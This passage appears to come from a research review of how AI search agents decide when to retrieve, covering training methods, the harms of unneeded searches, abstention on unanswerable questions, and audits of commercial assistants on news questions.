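Three other remedies test the alternative to a decision and base the training on the result.

**Preference pairs.** Zhang and colleagues return to each point where the agent searched and tell it to answer immediately instead. If that answer is right, they treat the search as needless and prefer the shorter attempt. If the agent's original answer was wrong, they make it search again and prefer the longer attempt. They then train the agent on 20,000 such pairs. Their rate of missed searches has the same weakness as the one in *Search Wisely*, because it counts any wrong final answer as a missed search.

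During training, *SAAS* has the current model attempt each question several times with search and several times without. This gives labels much like Kim's, except that they change as the model learns. If at least two attempts without search succeed, every search on that question reduces the agent's reward. If only attempts with search succeed, the agent is penalized only for searches beyond the smallest number that any successful attempt used. If the evidence is unclear, searches are not penalized. The penalty applies only to correct answers, so the agent can't increase its reward by skipping a search and guessing wrongly. It begins only after accuracy has stopped improving.

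**Stopping at the first right answer.** *AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) has the agent give a provisional answer after every search and treats the first correct answer as the point where the agent should have stopped. It rewards searches up to that point, with a larger reward if the agent gets there sooner, and penalizes later searches.

The table compares each remedy with the baseline agent in its own paper. The *SAAS* scores come from a judge model and the others from exact match, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

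| Remedy and model | Baseline | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B | same agent before the pairs | 41.5% → 42.9% | 2.62 → 2.53 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 14B | same agent before the pairs | 47.7% → 48.7% | 1.55 → 1.49 |
| *SAAS*, 3B | Search-R1 | 41.2% → 45.8% | 1.47 → 1.13 |
| *SAAS*, 7B | Search-R1 | 42.9% → 48.7% | 1.25 → 0.97 |
| Sun and colleagues, 3B | Search-R1 | 32.9% → 44.3% | 1.52 → 1.36 |
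| Sun and colleagues, 7B | Search-R1 | 46.8% → 48.0% | 2.36 → 1.27 |

All three remedies raised accuracy and reduced searches, but the baselines they were compared with may be unreliable. The *SAAS* paper reports 43.6% accuracy for HiPRAG, another trained agent, at the 3B size. Sun and colleagues got 7.9% when they reproduced the version of HiPRAG built on the same model. Differences in scoring and question sets are very unlikely to explain so large a gap, so at least one of the two set-ups probably didn't run HiPRAG as intended. Other baselines could have the same problem.

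Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on each kind of preference pair alone. Pairs about needless searches made the agents search less and miss more of the searches they needed, and pairs about missed searches did the opposite. That pattern is plausible, but in all six combinations of model and question set, training only on missed searches raised the rate of needless ones by exactly 3.00 percentage points and the running time by exactly 15%. Six separate measurements would almost never agree so closely, so these figures are not reliable evidence, and the paper's main results deserve some caution too.

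### Rewarding an admission of ignorance

An agent cannot answer some questions however much it searches. Training that rewards correct answers also makes it less likely to say "I don't know" in these cases, because a guess is sometimes right. In *EchoSpec* (2026), such training reduced the abstention rate from 47% to between 3% and 14% on questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted.

In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) directly reward a search agent for admitting that it doesn't know. The agent makes eight attempts at each question, and an attempt that ends in "I don't know" receives a reward of 0.5 only if none of the eight is correct. They mostly switch off this reward early in training, when the agent is still learning to search, and later for questions on which its attempts still give many different answers.

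These restrictions matter for the same reason that a fixed search penalty fails. When Liu and colleagues instead gave a 3B model a reward of 0.5 for every "I don't know", it abstained on 53% of questions and its accuracy was 30.6%, compared with 17% and 44.8% under the full method.

The next table compares the 7B version with an agent trained the same way but rewarded only for correctness. The figures are averages over four question sets, and the last two rows are calculated from the published accuracy and precision.

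| | Correctness reward | BAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right, as a share of all questions | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 51.7% | 57.8% |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 14% |
| Wrong | 48% | 36% |

With BAPO, the agent gave about one fewer right answer and about 12 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. If a wrong answer loses one point, the score per 100 questions rises from about 3 to 15. If it loses three, both agents score below zero and would score higher by abstaining every time.

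The BAPO agent's abstentions were reasonably well placed. The correctness-trained agent failed all five attempts on 77% of the questions that the BAPO agent declined. It solved the other 23% at least once, so some of the declined questions were answerable.

BAPO changes what the agent does when its searches have failed, but doesn't train the decision whether to search. How the agent handles failed searches matters to users because a wrong answer from a long chain of searches is hard for them to check.

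### Searching without reading

Many search tools return a list of short extracts, and the agent must open a result to see the full passage. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, studied agents that answer without opening any of the results. At its lowest reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini did this on 215 of 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, 261 of 1,000 from 2WikiMultihopQA and 617 of 1,000 from MuSiQue.

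An agent may search at the right time and find the right page, but fail to read it. This is easy to mistake for a gating error, because in the log a search followed by a wrong answer looks like a search that didn't help. The measures of missed searches in *Search Wisely* and by Zhang and colleagues could instead count it as stopping too early.

Roh and Han tested this by adding a rule to the surrounding software that rejected any answer until the agent had opened at least one passage. They kept the model, the search tool and the reasoning effort the same.

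| Question set | Answers without reading: before | With the rule | All questions: before | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 58.1% | 73.0% | 79.6% | 82.8% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 42.1% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 69.7% |
| MuSiQue | 22.5% | 37.4% | 34.2% | 43.6% |

The gains on the unread questions almost exactly account for the gains over all questions. On MuSiQue, for example, the unread questions made up 61.7% of the total and gained 14.9 points on average, which alone would raise the overall score by 9.2 points. The measured gain was 9.4 points.

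Pasting the top passage into the agent's context without making it open anything worked much less well. This raised scores by 3.9 points on MuSiQue, barely changed them on HotpotQA and lowered them by 7.4 points on 2WikiMultihopQA. Choosing to open a passage therefore seems to matter in itself, though it's unclear why.

The rule didn't help agents that already read well. At medium reasoning effort, accuracy stayed the same on HotpotQA but fell by 7 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 4 points on MuSiQue, in tests of 100 questions each. Forced reading used up steps, and on 2WikiMultihopQA the agent hit its step limit on 35% of questions, up from 15% without the rule.

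More reasoning doesn't always lead to more reading, either. When Roh and Han gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget of 1,024 tokens for hidden reasoning, the share of questions it answered without reading rose on all three question sets, by 6 to 43 percentage points, and it gave 44 to 73 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions.

### Better decisions or fewer searches

Training can make an agent more selective, but so far it has reduced searches more clearly than it has improved answers. An agent that learned to search less regardless of the question would lose correct answers, as happened under the fixed penalty. In the second stage of the *SAAS* training, the 3B agent went from about 2.0 searches per question to fewer than 1.0, while answer quality dipped slightly and then held steady. The agent must therefore have dropped mostly searches it didn't need.

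The results on TriviaQA show the selection more directly. The 7B model could answer 56% of these questions from memory. After *SAAS* training, it searched on 29% of the questions it could answer without search and averaged 0.56 searches per question overall. If it searched at most once on each question it could answer, it averaged about 0.9 searches on each of the others, roughly three times as many. Search-R1 searched on 91% of the TriviaQA questions that didn't require it.

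The *SAAS* agent was still far from good at choosing when to search. Averaged over seven question sets, it searched on 46% of the questions it could have answered without search. Search-R1 did so on 83%, but the rate was only 53% for a simple method that fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts, with no penalty for searching.

Labels that match the model seem to help. With fixed labels taken from the model before training, the 3B agent scored 42.8% with 1.07 searches per question. With labels updated as the model trained, it scored 45.8% with 1.13. Labels that are out of date by one training run can thus lower accuracy, which suggests that labels from a different model, as in Self-RAG, could lower it more.

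AutoSearch improved the agent's decision about when to stop searching, but not whether to search at all. On the three question sets that mostly ask for one fact, its 7B agent averaged between 1.04 and 1.09 searches per question, so it searched about once almost regardless of what it knew. The reward explains this, because the first provisional answer comes after the first search and training therefore never tests whether the agent needed that search. Sun and colleagues report that their agent over-searched on only 0.5% of TriviaQA questions, but their measure also starts from the first search and counts only searches made after the agent could already answer.

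Most of AutoSearch's gain in accuracy also came from parts of its training other than the reward for stopping early. Without that reward, the 3B agent scored 43.3% and used 3.28 searches per question. Adding it raised the score by one point, to 44.3%, and cut searches by nearly 60%, to 1.36. The other ten points of its lead over Search-R1 must come from the rest of the training, which includes a reward for searches that improve the provisional answer.

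Evidence from other methods is more limited. *KnowGPO* (2026) reports that its agent selectively cuts back on searching, averaging 9.8 searches on questions that only it solved and 10.9 on those that neither it nor a standard GRPO agent solved. The difference is small, and it may arise because agents search longer when they can't find an answer. *KbSD* (2026) trains an agent to imitate a copy of itself that receives hints about what it knows and how good the search results are. This made the agent's answers more reliable, but it could still search for answers it already had in memory.

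None of these comparisons includes the baseline needed to settle the matter, one that skips the same number of searches at random. The experiments also mostly use Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which have little stored knowledge and search clean copies of Wikipedia. Under those conditions, even perfect decisions about when to search could add few right answers, so better decisions would mainly reduce the number of searches. Stronger models have more right answers that a misleading search result could overturn, and on the open web they have more reason to keep checking after the first plausible result. *EchoSpec* found that its agents often stopped before reaching the primary evidence when many pages repeated the same claim, and that training on clean text collections never rewards them for searching further.

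## When searching makes answers worse

An unnecessary search can do harm because the model may base its answer on whatever text the search returned. A page may contradict something the model remembers correctly. A page on the right subject that lacks the answer may lead the model to guess, when it would otherwise have admitted that it didn't know. If a question has no answer, the model may keep searching until it finds something that looks like one.

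### Pages that contradict a correct memory

In the paired experiments, forced search made about a third of GPT-OSS-120B's best descriptions less accurate. One likely reason is that models tend to accept text they have just been given. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gave models text that conflicted with their own knowledge, and they usually adopted the text's answer on all but one question set. GPT and Claude models kept their own answers most often. Models that pointed out the conflict to the user were much more likely to keep their own answer. However, Gemini and two open models often noted a conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation.

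Even irrelevant text can have this effect. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a model that has learned who directed *The Dark Knight* but is given an unrelated passage about medieval poetry before answering. The paper cites a 2024 finding that six models did not use the answer they had learned in over 60% of such cases.

Guo, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Tool Trap*, measured trust in web sources with BrowseBench, a set of 1,500 questions on subjects such as medicine and finance. Their main measure of trust is

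$$\text{adoption rate} = \frac{\text{false items the model used}}{\text{false items its searches returned}}.$$

Across ten models, the rate of believing a false page ranged from 28.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 67.7% for Llama 3.1 70B. The same two models had the lowest and highest rates of unnecessary searching, at 24.8% and 52.9%, and the others fell in nearly the same order on both measures.

The adoption rate counts only cases where a search returned something false, so it doesn't show how often users would get a false answer. If searches returned something false for 5% of questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would repeat false information in about 1.4% of all its answers. The three-page paper also doesn't explain how the researchers identified false pages or decided that a search was unnecessary.

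Making models more sceptical of what they read can also make their answers worse. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a method that weighs the model's own knowledge against the retrieved text. When the retrieved fact was wrong, the method cut the share of wrong answers given without a warning from 69.2% to 11.1% for a Qwen model, and from 26.4% to 14.1% for a Llama model. But on questions about housing law, where the Qwen model's own knowledge was mostly wrong, it did worse using the method at its planned setting than when it relied on the text.

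Models can also rely too heavily on their memory. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after their training cutoffs, such as which club a footballer plays for. On 8 of 49 claims about sport, Qwen3-8B affirmed the outdated fact even with the current Wikipedia page in its prompt. The paper also examined cases in which the model named the wrong club. The new club ranked above the old one in some of the later layers, but below it in the last few. A model that gave less weight to retrieved text would presumably make more of these errors.

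### Text that doesn't contain the answer

Retrieved text can be relevant without being enough to answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which famous laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A page that explains how mistyped addresses cause the error is relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

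*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is wrong. A page with false information can therefore count as sufficient, and a system can check for sufficiency without knowing the correct answer.

People labelled 115 difficult question-text pairs for the study and judged the text sufficient in 63. The table shows how five models from 2024 did.

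| Model | Sufficient text: wrong | Insufficient text: right | Insufficient text: abstained | Insufficient text: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 10% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17% | 8% | 73% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 10% | 56% | 35% |

When given insufficient text, the models abstained on at least half the questions but still answered 15–40% of them wrongly. Each percentage is based on only 52 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

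The table doesn't show whether the models would have abstained if given no text. Joren and colleagues found that adding retrieved text cut abstention from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of that drop is desirable, because the text often contained the answer. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma's share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no text to 66.1% with insufficient text. That comparison probably overstates the effect, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient text.

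A system that abstained whenever the text was insufficient to answer the question would lose many right answers. On three larger question sets, the strongest models were right on 35–62% of questions with insufficient text. The models had learned some of these answers in training, and for others the text supplied a missing piece. Joren and colleagues therefore combined a sufficiency check with the model's stated confidence to decide when to abstain. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%.

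Training a model to abstain was less successful. The researchers trained a small Mistral model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers. After training, it abstained on only 1–2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 12%.

### Questions with no answer

Xie and colleagues built OverSearchQA, a test with 594 unanswerable questions and 594 answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions ask for something nobody knows, some have a false premise, and others are too vague to answer without clarification. The researchers chose answerable questions similar in meaning and length to the unanswerable ones, so that models couldn't easily tell the two groups apart by style. For example, they paired the question about tiger eggs with "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?"

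Nine models answered the questions with and without a tool that let them search Wikipedia up to ten times per question and returned three short passages per search. On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these as relative changes, a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss. The loss may be slightly smaller, because the nine models' published abstention scores without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%.

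One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the loss. Its rate of correct abstention fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the average for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. The last column of the next table, calculated from the published scores, excludes Hermes.

| Question type | Right answers, without → with search | Correct abstention, without → with search | Correct abstention, other eight models |
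|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% | 63% → 64% |
| False premise | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% | 68% → 64% |
| Too vague | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% | 27% → 23% |

Search caused the largest relative loss on vague questions, which the paper describes as the worst affected, but the largest loss in percentage points was on questions with false premises. The models also handled vague questions badly without search, answering nearly three quarters of them outright.

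Search can lead a model to answer a question whose premise it would otherwise reject. When asked for two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini without search pointed out that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named the Australian and Chinese water dragons, which are lizards that can eat small rodents, so its answer reversed predator and prey. When asked for the location of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 explained without search that no verified location exists, but with search it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania.

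These results measure the effect of having a search tool, not the harm from a single wrong decision to search. The models chose whether to use the tool and often didn't. They may have stopped abstaining on some questions where they never searched, since offering a tool can itself change how a model answers. The judge's instructions could also have lowered the scores with search, because they treat it as a failure to abstain when a model keeps searching without questioning the user's request.

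Xie and colleagues also took the questions a model had answered correctly, cut its searches short, and found the smallest number of searches that still led to a correct answer. Six models averaged 0.62 searches on these questions but needed only 0.36, so they made about 70% more searches than necessary. This measure leaves out every question the model got wrong, so it can't show how often a search made an answer worse.

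### Tokens per correct answer

To compare accuracy with cost, Xie and colleagues measure tokens per correct answer:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,n_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}.$$

For each question $q$, $g_q$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $x_q$ is the number it reads, and $n_q$ is the number of searches. Correct abstentions count as correct responses.

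Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches once on each of 100 questions. If the reading counts as 500 tokens and the search as another 500, the total for each question is 200 + 500 + 500 = 1,200 tokens. If the model answers 60 questions correctly, it uses 2,000 tokens per correct answer.

Search doubled the nine models' average, from 382 to 765. For most models, wrongly answering an unanswerable question used the most resources, because they often kept searching.

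The formula seems to understate the cost of searching. Its weights are based on prices of about $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per thousand searches. At those prices, one search costs about as much as 8,300 output tokens, but the formula counts it as 500.

### What makes the problem worse

Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled its tokens per correct answer, from 517 to 1,492. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 0.5 percentage points and correct abstention fell by 1.2, changes small enough to be chance. Allowing more searches had a larger effect, with correct abstention falling from 52.3% to 46.3% as the researchers raised the limit on o4-mini's own search tool from 0 to 19 searches. The average of answer accuracy and correct abstention was highest with a limit of three searches, at 60.9%. With a limit of 19, it was 60.1%, and the number of tokens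 per correct answer had almost doubled.

Six of the models also searched three other sources of text. The first row is calculated from the same six models' scores without search.

| Source | Right answers | Correct abstention | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 59.8% | 52.5% | 324 |
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| General web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
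| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

Live web search gave the most right answers but the fewest correct abstentions. It lowered abstention by 6 points compared with no search, while current Wikipedia lowered it by just over 2. The researchers suggest that the web's mixed signals make it harder for models to recognise a question as unanswerable. The general web text led to about the same abstention as current Wikipedia but cost 3.6 times as much, because the models searched far more.

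Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations with up to eight other questions before the test question. After answerable questions, the model became less likely to abstain when it should. After unanswerable ones, its abstention stayed stable or improved slightly.

For unanswerable questions, the researchers had a model check whether each retrieved document suggested that the question was flawed or had no known answer. The next table gives the range of correct abstention across six models.

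| Retrieved documents suggesting the question is unanswerable | Correct abstention |
|---|---|
| None | 16–20% |
| Some, up to half | 36–57% |
| More than half, but not all | 72–84% |
| All | 89–99% |

Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for these questions contained any sign that they had no answer. People write far more about what is known than about what is unknown, so a search rarely returns a page explaining that a question has no answer.

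The table may exaggerate how much the documents matter. A question that many pages describe as unsolved is probably easier to recognise as unanswerable even without retrieving those pages. When Xie and colleagues added ten invented documents per question explaining why the information was unavailable, correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suggest that the search often failed to return these documents, or returned them among many misleading ones.

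### Prompts that restore abstention

Changing the prompt worked much better than adding documents. The researchers tried three changes with the same six models and current Wikipedia.

| Prompt | Right answers | Correct abstention | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Warns that the question may be unanswerable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Adds worked examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
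| First asks whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |

Each change raised correct abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than 2 points. Accuracy fell further for some models, including Llama-3.3-70B, which lost 5.5 points with the simple warning.

The result for worked examples may be too favourable, because one example asks who will be president of the United States in 2050 and the test includes almost the same question about 2075. Still, the simple warning raised abstention by more than search had lowered it. The researchers didn't try the prompts without search, so search may still reduce abstention when a prompt encourages the model to abstain.

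### Distracting results on questions that need a search

Search can also mislead a model on questions it can't answer reliably from memory. Hu and colleagues traced such failures on their 144 questions about fast-changing facts. They first checked whether the search had found the necessary information, then gave the model only the right pages. If it now answered correctly, they added the other results back. If the model failed again, those results had misled it.

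GPT-5.4 made an error after retrieval in 88.9% of its failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all of its failures, most often because conflicting results misled the model. Poor queries or missing pages contributed to only 27.8% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23.1% of Gemini's, and some failures had both kinds of cause. The published percentages and significance tests are consistent with samples of just 18 and 26 failures, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the imbalance is too large to be due to chance.

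Whether search helped could depend on the search tool. Compared with answering from memory, GPT-5.4 gained 21.5 points with OpenAI's own search, but lost 7.6 with Tavily, a commercial tool, and 12.5 with DuckDuckGo. Qwen3.8-27B scored 16.7% from memory and improved with every search tool, scoring between 31.9% and 47.2%. The same tool could therefore help the weaker model and harm the stronger one, because the stronger model had more correct answers that search could replace with wrong ones.

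Hu and colleagues also found that models relied heavily on dates and web addresses to decide which pages to trust. Swapping the addresses of reliable and unreliable pages, without changing their content, lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. Having a model judge each document before answering raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% when some pages were fabricated or given false dates, but lowered it from 55.6% to 52.8% when the misleading pages were all genuine.

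### Weighing the harm against the gain

For most questions, the accuracy that search adds outweighs the harm. In the test by Xie and colleagues, search gained 13.3 right answers per 100 answerable questions and lost 7.0 correct abstentions per 100 unanswerable ones. If both count equally, search lowers the overall score only when the share of unanswerable questions exceeds

$$\frac{13.3}{13.3 + 7.0} \approx 66\%.$$

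If wrongly answering an unanswerable question counts three times as much, the break-even share falls to 39%. The questions came from existing test sets, not from users, so it is hard to say how close real use comes to either figure. Users probably ask few obviously impossible questions, but they may ask many vague ones.

The gains are larger for facts that have changed. Walters and colleagues found that search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 points when models had to judge whether a claim was still true. Models gave outdated answers 6.4% of the time when they saw only the search extracts without opening a page, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. Search also improved the results of all 13 models in Hu and colleagues' main comparison, by 2 to 31 points.

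Search is harder to justify when a model can already answer well from memory. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) gave four models the option to search while estimating figures on topics such as health and personality. The estimates made with search were better in only 39.8% of comparisons. The typical error rose by 140% for a Claude Sonnet model and by 77% for a Gemini Pro model, while GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four on this task, seemed to improve. The test was preliminary, with 25 questions per topic, but its results are consistent with GPT-5.4's losses with outside search tools.

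A better retrieval gate could prevent some of this harm by stopping a model from searching when it already has a good answer. But it can't prevent the errors Hu and colleagues found on questions that need a search. To avoid those, the model has to get better at judging the pages it finds.

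## Assistants in public use

The experiments so far mostly used search tools and instructions that researchers had chosen. In a public assistant, the vendor chooses both, and users see only the answer and perhaps some links. Outside tests show that assistants differ greatly in how often they search, but provide much less evidence about whether they search when a question requires it.

### How vendors describe the trigger

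Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer developers a search tool that the model can choose whether to use. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request involves recent events, current prices and scores, or facts about people, organisations or products that may have changed, and when it is explicitly asked to search. It answers directly if a request draws on established facts or asks for creative writing.

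This list describes how Claude tends to behave, but the software doesn't enforce it. In the test by Phukan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 often failed to check whether a person had died, even though a death changes the facts about that person. In the documentation's sample response, Claude looks up the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date, which is an established fact, although the imagined user may have asked for a search. Developers can make Claude search more or less readily by changing its instructions.

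According to Google's current documentation, Gemini determines whether a search can improve the answer. Wu and colleagues found that this benefit is harder to predict than the need for a search. OpenAI's developer guide states only that the model chooses whether to search based on the prompt.

The model does not always decide whether to search. In an older OpenAI interface for developers, it searches before every answer. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, but users can also select Search themselves or redo an existing answer with web results. In workplace accounts, administrators can turn search off for some members. A search in a ChatGPT conversation, or the lack of one, may therefore not reflect the model's judgement.

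Google once gave developers a threshold to set. Under a feature that Google called dynamic retrieval, Gemini gave each prompt a score from 0 to 1 for how much it could benefit from fresh information. The system searched if the score reached the threshold, which was 0.3 by default. Google published five examples:

| Prompt | Score | Google's comment | Search at 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about peonies | 0.13 | Search not needed | No |
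| Suggest a toy for a two-year-old | 0.36 | Search not needed | Yes |
| Give a recipe for Asian-inspired guacamole | 0.55 | Search optional | Yes |
| Explain a Google product and its billing | 0.72 | Search needed | Yes |
| Name the winner of the latest Formula 1 race | 0.97 | Search needed | Yes |

At the default setting, the toy request would trigger a search that Google considered unnecessary. A low threshold makes sense if a missed search does more harm than an unnecessary one. Google said in its announcement that it avoided searching every time because of the added cost and delay. In the documentation, it advised developers to collect typical prompts, sort them by score and choose a suitable threshold. According to Google's cloud documentation, only Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 supported the feature. With Gemini 3, developers pay for each query the model decides to run.

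### How often assistants search

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared five AI search systems in September 2025. Two of them, GPT-4o with a search tool and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could choose whether to search. On 249 questions about the capitals of countries and territories, GPT-4o never searched and Gemini always did. Both answered every question correctly, so all of Gemini's searches were over-retrieval. The only error came from AI Overviews, Google's summaries above its search results, which gave Atlanta as the capital of the country of Georgia.

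On the other questions, GPT-4o's search rate varied widely by subject. The percentages below come from the published counts for US users.

| Questions | GPT-4o searched |
|---|---|
| Computer science topics | 1 of 418 (0.2%) |
| Queries typed into Bing | 4 of 847 (0.5%) |
| Political topics | 10 of 280 (3.6%) |
| Questions from ChatGPT logs | 97 of 1,425 (6.8%) |
| US executive orders of 2025 | 136 of 596 (22.8%) |
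| Shopping | 64 of 160 (40.0%) |

Gemini searched on more than 99.5% of questions. The two models' knowledge is unlikely to differ enough to justify both rates.

The clearest sign of under-retrieval comes from the questions about executive orders. The tested version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and the orders from January to July 2025, so the model couldn't have learned about them in training. It still answered 77% of these questions without searching. Kirsten and colleagues didn't grade the answers for accuracy, and the model could have answered some of the questions in general terms.

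They did inspect answers about subjects that were trending on Google. When asked for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, GPT-4o answered that he was alive. This query mentioned the death, unlike the requests that models failed on in Phukan and colleagues' test. Across the trending queries, GPT-4o with optional search covered 51% of the relevant topics that a model had identified across all the systems' answers, while a version that always searches covered 72%. The gap is consistent with the optional-search version skipping searches it needed, but coverage doesn't measure accuracy, and longer answers tend to cover more topics.

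These figures are not the search rates of ChatGPT or the Gemini app, because the researchers used the developer interfaces. They also limited the questions from the ChatGPT logs to short ones that began with a word such as "what" or "how" and for which Google showed an AI Overview. The models are also old. In the civic-information benchmark described earlier, GPT-5.4 searched far more often than Gemini 3 Flash, the reverse of the order here.

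### Questions from the day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested newer assistants on questions that nearly always call for a search. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they had Gemini 3 Flash write 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News reports in six languages. Six assistants, each with its vendor's search tool, answered all 2,100 questions.

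| Assistant | Right answers | Answers with at least one link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

When the researchers repeated the test on one day in April without the five answer options, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%.

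The prompts asked the assistants to cite any sources they consulted, so the last column roughly shows how often they searched. GPT-5 got 15% of the questions wrong but left only 2.2% of its answers without a link. Unless it invented links, at least 85% of its errors came after a search. This was an easy test of the decision to search, though, because the questions gave the day's date and the request for sources was a hint to search.

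Three judge models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8%, the assistant had found nothing relevant, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the right subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but English-language shipping reports put it at 10–12%, and assistants used those reports. Only 3.3% of errors came from misreading the right source. Assistants were 79% accurate on Hindi questions and 89–91% accurate on questions in the other languages.

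Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is retrieval rather than reasoning. Hu and colleagues, however, found that most failures on fast-changing facts came after the search had returned the right information. The questions may explain part of the difference, since a detail from one local news report is hard to find, while a well-known record appears on many conflicting pages. The news study's evidence on causes is also weaker, because its three judge models only labelled the errors and all agreed on just 54.5% of them.

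The largest error category includes both searches that found nothing and decisions not to search. It covers 581 of the 12,600 answers, so if the labels are right, missed searches can explain errors in at most 4.6% of answers. The true share is probably much lower for current assistants, because GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, made 43% of all errors.

### What switching search off measures

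Suzgun and colleagues also gave the assistants the English-language questions with search disabled. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. The drop ranged from 31 points for GPT-5 to 46 for Grok 4, whose errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day on 25 daily questions. Random guessing would have scored 20%, but many questions were about new developments in stories the models already knew, so they could use the answer options to make an informed guess.

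In the notation of the earlier sections, this comparison measures

$$s_{\text{own choice}} - s_{\text{never}}.$$

The comparison shows how much search helps an assistant, but not how well the assistant chooses when to search. An assistant that searched on every question could show the same gap as one that chose perfectly. Measuring how well an assistant chooses would take a full paired experiment that included questions needing no search. Better choices about when to search couldn't have raised accuracy much on these news questions, since even the least accurate assistant in the comparison scored 89%.

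The gap also depends on what the search engine can find. For GPT-5, it was 31 points in English and 15 in Hindi. The Hindi gap was smaller because GPT-5's searches found the right article less often, not because it knew more of the news, since it scored near 60% without search. A small gap is therefore not evidence that a model could have skipped the search.

Real questions also contain mistakes. Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in some English questions, such as the organisation behind a figure, and added "insufficient information" as a sixth option. The accuracy of four assistants fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, with GPT-5 lowest and Grok 4 highest. In a separate check, GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that the assistants searched for material that fitted the user's version. They didn't run these questions without search, so it is unclear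 whether searching made the assistants more likely to accept false details, as it seemed to in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

### Outdated answers in the broadcasters' audit

Journalists have also judged full-length answers to news questions. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The study followed a smaller one by the BBC in February 2025.

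beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that the assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time. Library Learning Space, which also reposted the announcement, reports serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

The audit's 20% figure is the relevant one for gating because it includes outdated information. An assistant that names a former officeholder as the current one has probably answered from memory, since most pages published recently would have the right name. But the 20% also includes invented details, so the share of answers that were out of date must be lower, perhaps far lower. Some outdated answers could also have come from an old article that the assistant found and took to be current. The audit's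 sourcing figures don't measure missed searches, because an assistant can find the right page and then credit the wrong one.

EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Repeated rounds could show whether outdated answers become rarer, particularly if the broadcasters counted them separately.

### Vendors' own error rates

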